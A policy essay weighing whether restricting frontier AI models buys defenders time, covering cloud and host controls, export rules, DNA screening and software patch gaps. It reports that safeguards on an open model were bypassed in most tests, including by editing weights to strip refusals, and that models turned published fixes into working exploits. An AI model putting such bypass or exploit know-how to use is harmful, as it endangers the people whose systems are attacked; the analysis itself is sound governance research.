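Someone who can't afford that hardware can rent it, so cloud providers are the most obvious intermediaries for AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American providers verify foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, notes that export controls have since expanded to cover remote cloud computing.

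Checks on large training runs are practical because few customers need thousands of chips at once. Running a finished model is much harder to notice. GLM-5.3, the open model that can build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, would fit on three data-centre chips, which would rent for $12 an hour at an illustrative $4 per chip. A rule that covered rentals this small would also apply to start-ups, students and laboratories. The provider usually couldn't tell from the rental alone which model a customer was running without inspecting the customer's files or computations, which many businesses would refuse to allow.

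Identity checks can also be crude. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The company has since checked the identity documents of individuals who apply for its restricted cybersecurity programme. Vetting thousands of applicants for a special programme is much easier than establishing the nationality of every customer.

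People who run a model on their own machines avoid cloud checks. The best open models are too large for most personal computers, which limits how many people can do this until smaller models catch up. According to Epoch AI, open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on general tests. Britain's AI Security Institute puts the leading open models four to seven months behind in hacking. If both gaps applied to the same dangerous skill, most new users would need rented hardware for at most five to eight months before a consumer card was enough. Companies, universities and well-funded criminal groups could avoid the checks from the start by buying their own servers.

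Running a model locally also doesn't indicate bad intentions. Kembery points out that small models on personal devices avoid the privacy problems of cloud computing. A hospital and a criminal might both choose one to keep their data away from an outside company.

### Duties on sites that host models

Most people find and download open-weight models through a few large websites, such as Hugging Face. Regulators could require these sites to verify who uploads a powerful model, hold it for testing before anyone can download it, and remove it if officials find a serious danger. Many hosts already have a legal duty to remove illegal material, which people can report through procedures in American copyright law and the EU's Digital Services Act.

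A delay before publication would be far more useful than removal afterwards. If people download a model 1,000 times an hour and the site removes it after two days, as many as 48,000 copies may already exist. The site could block new uploads of the same file, but a user who retrains or compresses the model produces a different file. The site would then have to identify the model from its behaviour or the pattern of its weights, which is harder than matching a file.

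People can also share models without a host. In early 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody leaked it through BitTorrent, a system that lets users copy files directly from one another. The French company Mistral released a model later that year by posting a BitTorrent link. A determined attacker would therefore still find a banned model, but might have to look harder and risk downloading a file that somebody had tampered with.

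Host duties would mainly reduce casual use. That could matter when a capability is dangerous if used impulsively, because many impulsive people give up when a task becomes inconvenient. The duties would do little against an organised group and nothing about copies that people already have at home.

### Export controls on open weights

The order that shut down Mythos 5 in June 2026 was the first American export control on access to an AI model. It covered foreign users anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Its legal basis was unclear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends its model a question and receives an answer. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later,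 after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), it did so partly because comparable capabilities were available elsewhere.

For a hosted model, the government at least had a company that could block users, but no company controls who uses an open-weight model after release. The Biden administration had recognised this in January 2025, when it placed export controls on the weights of the largest closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025. Khawam argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

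One such chokepoint is the decision to publish. Congress could require American developers to get a licence before they release a dangerous model, but the courts might object, as they did over encryption. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads, so the case for treating them as speech is weaker than it was for encryption source code, which programmers wrote and discussed.

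American licensing would also miss the developers who matter most here. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and the US government has no authority over a Chinese company's decision to publish in China. Hedlin proposes that the United States make safer open-weight models a national priority. Such models might win over honest users who currently rely on Chinese ones, but an attacker could still choose the least safe model available.

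The Chinese government has more direct power over those releases. Some observers took President Xi Jinping's July 2026 call for open source and sharing as a commitment to open models. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's next point was a demand for stronger awareness of risk and for "security and controllability". Webster thinks China has not yet decided how to balance openness and security. Chinese limits on open releases would probably slow the spread of dangerous capabilities much more than any American export rule, at least until developers elsewhere caught up.

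According to Just Security, export controls can buy time but are unlikely to succeed when people across the world modify and share open models. The controls are most useful on physical goods such as chip-making equipment. They may delay the next model, but anyone who has already downloaded the current one can keep using it.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA are another kind of intermediary. They cannot control who runs an AI model, but someone who uses one to design a pathogen may still need to order DNA from them. Screening their orders works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, an open model at home or a textbook.

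The present system is badly inconsistent. An American laboratory must register with the federal pathogen programme before it can hold the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, and the FBI vets everyone who will have access to it. The government was closely watching 230 known organisations in this way. Yet in the MIT study that Amodei cites, nearly every supplier filled an order containing the virus's sequence, so almost any customer could have ordered the raw material by post.

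Better screening at most companies would not be enough if attackers could simply try another. Suppose that 90% of suppliers would refuse a dangerous order, and that an attacker approaches five at random. The chance that at least one accepts is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

If suppliers report every refusal and the police stop the attacker after the first report, the chance of success falls to 10%. A duty to report suspicious orders could therefore help as much as a large improvement in screening. Suppliers would also need to share information, because an attacker might order a sequence in harmless-looking pieces from several companies.

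Attackers could also get around the suppliers by buying a benchtop machine that makes DNA or stealing a natural sample from a laboratory. Some toxins on the federal list, such as ricin, come from plants. Regulators can partly address the risk from benchtop machines by requiring them to screen sequences before printing and by recording who buys them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also recommends tracking access to dangerous materials. There are far fewer machines and suppliers than computers that can run a model, so these measures are much easier to enforce than controls on the software.

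### What a home user escapes

The table assumes that a person has downloaded the weights and runs the model on equipment they own.

| Measure | Does it reach the home user? |
|---|---|
| Identity checks by cloud providers | No |
| Duties on sites that host models | Only before the download |
| Export controls on weights | Only if they prevent the original release |
| DNA synthesis screening | Yes, if the user needs a supplier |

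DNA screening is the only one of the four that still applies after someone downloads the model, because it controls something else the user needs. Hacking gives regulators fewer such opportunities. An extortionist who breaks into a hospital's computers has to collect the ransom, usually in cryptocurrency, and governments can require exchanges to identify customers who convert it into ordinary money. A spy or saboteur doesn't need to collect a payment and can attack over an ordinary internet connection.

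## Whether defenders use the time that restriction buys

Regulators can do little about a person who runs a downloaded model at home, so the harm that person can do depends largely on whether the targets have already fixed their weaknesses. Restricting a capability for a few months is worthwhile only if defenders use that time to fix them. The year 2026 offers a test. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which builds exploits about as well, around 28 August. Defenders with early access therefore had about 143 days.

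### What early access produced

Defenders found flaws quickly. By 22 May, Anthropic and about fifty Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. If the 62% rate holds for the rest, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

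Repairing the flaws took much longer. Someone has to reproduce each one, reassess its severity, check that no fix exists and write a report. The project's maintainers, who are usually volunteers, then have to write a patch. This took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Many maintainers were already struggling with worthless AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Openwall (2026), a security site, quotes Anthropic's public count for 22 May. Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, examined the figures again in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* as the project approached five months.

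| | 22 May | About the start of September |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 on Anthropic's dashboard, 202 in its detailed ledger |

Even on the higher count, maintainers had patched only about a sixth of the flaws reported to them. The backlog, excluding patched flaws, withdrawn reports and duplicates, grew from about 1,500 flaws to about 1,900. Going by the dashboard, maintainers fixed a little over 20 a week during the summer. At that pace, 3,900 serious flaws would take more than three years to fix.

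Some of the backlog matters less than its size suggests. Where Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. The ledger listed more withdrawn reports than fixed flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received five findings from Mythos, and only one was a real vulnerability.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was more suspicious, complaining in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic had a reasonable excuse in May, since the industry normally gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. That practice explains the secrecy better than it explains why so few flaws had been patched by September.

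Companies that repair their own code patched flaws much faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, a less capable, generally available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. They didn't have to persuade an overworked volunteer to accept each fix. Their flaws may have been easier to fix, but the difference suggests that open-source projects needed more people to write and check patches at least as much as they needed a better model for finding bugs.

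### Who was left out

Glasswing had only about 200 members even after it expanded in June. Outside organisations benefited when a member fixed software they used, but they couldn't use the model to examine their own systems.

Some customers then lost access altogether. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the June ban on foreign users came after Amazon warned the White House about a way around Fable's safeguards. The ban kept both models offline for nearly three weeks, about an eighth of the time between Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

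The Five Eyes cyber security agencies published their warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), on 22 June, during that ban. It predicted that frontier AI would transform both attack and defence and told leaders, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* quotes a further warning that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation was shrinking. An organisation that started work on 22 June had 67 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

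### The disclosures of October 2026

Attackers were already quick to use newly published flaws. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reported that in September they began exploiting a flaw in GitLab, a system for storing and managing code, a day after it was disclosed.

A rush of more serious flaws followed in October, including two with the maximum severity score of 10 that GitLab had to fix. eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026) warned that the fixes of 12 October did not cover the second flaw, which could let an attacker run code on a company's server without logging in. That flaw affected versions going back 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026).

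Installing the obvious update wasn't always enough. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) describes an attempted break-in at Alpine Linux, an open-source operating system project. The project rebuilt its server and discovered that upgrading GitLab alone had not fixed the flaw, because it was in Ruby, the programming language GitLab runs on.

The best-known case was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, recounts how two security teams used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to find the flaws and build exploits for them. One team was working for an OpenAI programme that helps open-source projects. An audit had found one of the flaws in 2024, but the PHP Foundation did not fix it because nobody could work out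 how to exploit it and the foundation had more urgent problems.

Even a small group of well-meaning companies couldn't keep the flaws secret until 22 October, when a fix was due. News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, and PHP moved the fix forward by a day. The PHP Foundation blamed one security company for leaking a video of the exploit and another for publishing fixes six hours early. Silcock reports that attackers were already using the flaws when the official fix came out.

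Many servers couldn't receive the fix. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) cites a count of 884,000 internet-facing machines that reported PHP versions too old to get it, 59% of all those that reported a version. Some of the 884,000 may not have been vulnerable. Silcock also notes an argument that AI-written exploits often rely on unrealistic assumptions about the target, so the danger was exaggerated.

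### What investigators can trace to open models

The October disclosures show that people were finding serious flaws faster, but not whether defenders or attackers were gaining. A disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw first, as with PHP2Shell, but attackers can also learn from it where to look. So a rise in disclosures can accompany better defence, more attacks or both.

Attackers exploited the GitLab flaw in September and, by Silcock's account, the PHP flaws in October. Closed models helped to find the PHP flaws. The claim that attackers used GLM-5.3 or another open-weight model is an inference from the timing of the attacks and the models' abilities.

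Evidence suggests that the attackers mostly used closed models. The hacker in Uren's account, for instance, used two of them to break into at least 14 companies. As of 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3*.

That record is biased toward closed models, because the companies that host them keep logs and publish reports on misuse. Someone who runs an open model privately leaves no such logs. Suppose investigators can identify the model in one of every five attacks that use a closed model, but only one of every fifty that use an open one. Equal numbers of attacks would then produce ten times as many public reports about closed models.

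In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, saw little public evidence that much had changed, although GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, with more attacks but no sudden change in the level of risk. He thought that warnings of crippled infrastructure were turning out to be wrong.

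The quiet month after GLM-5.3's arrival is weak evidence about the effect a leak in April would have had. Mozilla and other Glasswing members had spent almost five months repairing their software before GLM-5.3 arrived. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before any of that work was done. A month is also a short time for criminals to build a new model into their operations.

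Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on 30 October, after the PHP and GitLab disclosures. He largely stood by his earlier argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive and turbulent change in how the whole industry works with software, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for it. He also gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability.

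Lambert's main reason for not going further is that a flaw is only one part of an attack. A criminal with a Firefox exploit, for example, still has to get people to visit a website that contains it. Lambert had also seen reports that emergency cybersecurity teams were under strain, which he took as a sign that the system was working. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had just paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions, but he was reluctant to draw conclusions from an industry with a long history of hacks.

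### Whether wide access favours defenders

Saxe expects wide access to favour defenders, who have more people and computing power than attackers and can find bugs before release. Defenders also have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly, because they are already losing.

Saxe's priorities are mostly basic repairs: closing administrator pages that anyone can reach, requiring a second form of login, replacing outdated software and limiting what each account can do. British data supports this emphasis. *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses. It Revealed Them* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations came through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Recent state-backed attacks mostly exploited known flaws and didn't rely on advanced autonomous AI. Organisations didn't need access to Mythos to deal with many of these weaknesses.

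Saxe also objects to relying on Chinese open models, which could be running commands on servers across the United States and its allies. He considers that a bigger danger than the help attackers would get from stronger American open models. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July break-in shows that defenders already depend on Chinese models when closed models refuse. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article considers this overstated.

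The best evidence against Saxe's optimism comes from an Epoch AI experiment on the patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix before Mozilla sends it out. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that GLM-5.3 worked backwards from published fixes to the flaws and built a website that could read any file on the computer of anyone who loaded it. The attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

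*GLM-5.3*, from the Russian site Linux.org.ru, reports that the attack worked on all six Firefox releases from 17 September to 26 October, after 12 to 48 hours of work each time. Mozilla closed a crucial hole on 27 October. A similar attempt on Chrome failed despite about $100,000 of spending, so some defenders can hold out against the same model, at least for now.

The patch gap partly cancels the advantage that Saxe expects from faster bug-finding. Attackers can learn from every fix that defenders publish how to break into machines that haven't installed it. If a fix takes 45 days to reach a user and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit from it, the user is vulnerable for 43 days. According to Blanco, Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn one publicly known flaw into an exploit for $20.40.

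Monitoring, which Saxe wants for closed models, can't catch people who use an open model privately. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, depending on the technique. The most effective method, editing the model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse, cost about $4,400. Saxe shares this worry. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes how criminals could run teams of AI hacking agents in private, and an interview with ChinaTalk covers how states might turn models such as GLM and Kimi into far more powerful weapons.

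None of this shows that restricting American models would have helped. GLM-5.3 was a Chinese model, and a ban on Mythos would not have removed GLM-5.3 from anyone's computer. Epoch AI's results are a better argument for delivering fixes faster. Its researchers recommend shortening the patch gap and staggering the publication of fixes for flaws that an attacker could combine.

### Why biological defences take longer

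A software company can copy a finished fix to millions of machines at almost no cost, but vaccines have to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later, a record that built on years of earlier research. Fully vaccinating about half the world's population took until the end of 2021, almost two years after the genome appeared.

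The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut vaccine development to 100 days. Manufacturing and delivery would take more time. Development also can't begin until scientists have the pathogen, so restricting access to an AI model for a time doesn't give them a head start on the vaccine itself.

Governments can use the time that restriction buys to prepare defences that work against many diseases, such as protective equipment, laboratories that monitor for new outbreaks and spare vaccine factories. These take years to fund and build, and officials may neglect them even when there is time. The United States handed out about 85 million high-quality respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived more than a decade later.

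Nobody has measured the lag for biological weapons skills. If it is only a few months, defenders could start and finish almost none of these preparations in that time. Screening DNA orders is quicker to introduce, but it can't replace a vaccine once a disease is spreading.

### Comparing defence time with the lag

Adaptation can keep up with a spreading capability if defences take less time than the lag. Let D be the average time a defence takes and L the capability lag. If defenders have the same chance of finishing in any month, the share still exposed when the lag ends is

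e^(−L/D)

The table uses the 143 days between Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights as the lag. The patching times come from the industry's usual practice, which gives users about 45 days to install a fix before anyone publishes the details. The figure for old servers is a minimum, because hundreds of thousands of machines were still running PHP 8.1 or an older version 293 days after support for 8.1 ended on 31 December 2025.

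| Defence | Average time (D) | D divided by the lag | Exposed when the lag ends | Exposed with 30 more days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch written in two weeks, installed 45 days later | 59 days | 0.4 | 9% | 5% |
| Patch written in 90 days, installed 45 days later | 135 days | 0.9 | 35% | 28% |
| Replacing old PHP servers | At least 293 days | At least 2.0 | 61% | 55% |
| Vaccinating half the world | 720 days | 5.0 | 82% | 79% |

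The vaccine row illustrates how long a worldwide medical campaign takes, since work on a real vaccine would start only after an attack. The patching rows are optimistic because they assume someone finds and reports the flaw on the first day. At the slower pace, a flaw reported more than eight days after Mythos Preview was announced would still be unpatched on some machines when GLM-5.3 came out.

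An extra month of restriction helps most when a defence takes about as long as the lag. It helps less with the fastest patches, which most defenders have already installed by then, and with vaccination, which most are still far from completing. If the lag were seven months, the top of AISI's range for hacking, the slower patching process would leave about 21% of machines exposed instead of 35%.

In this formula, halving the time a defence takes has the same effect as doubling the lag. For the slower patches, either would reduce the exposed share from 35% to 12%. Mozilla can shorten its own patch gap without anyone's permission, but doubling the lag would probably require Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all to hold back their models.
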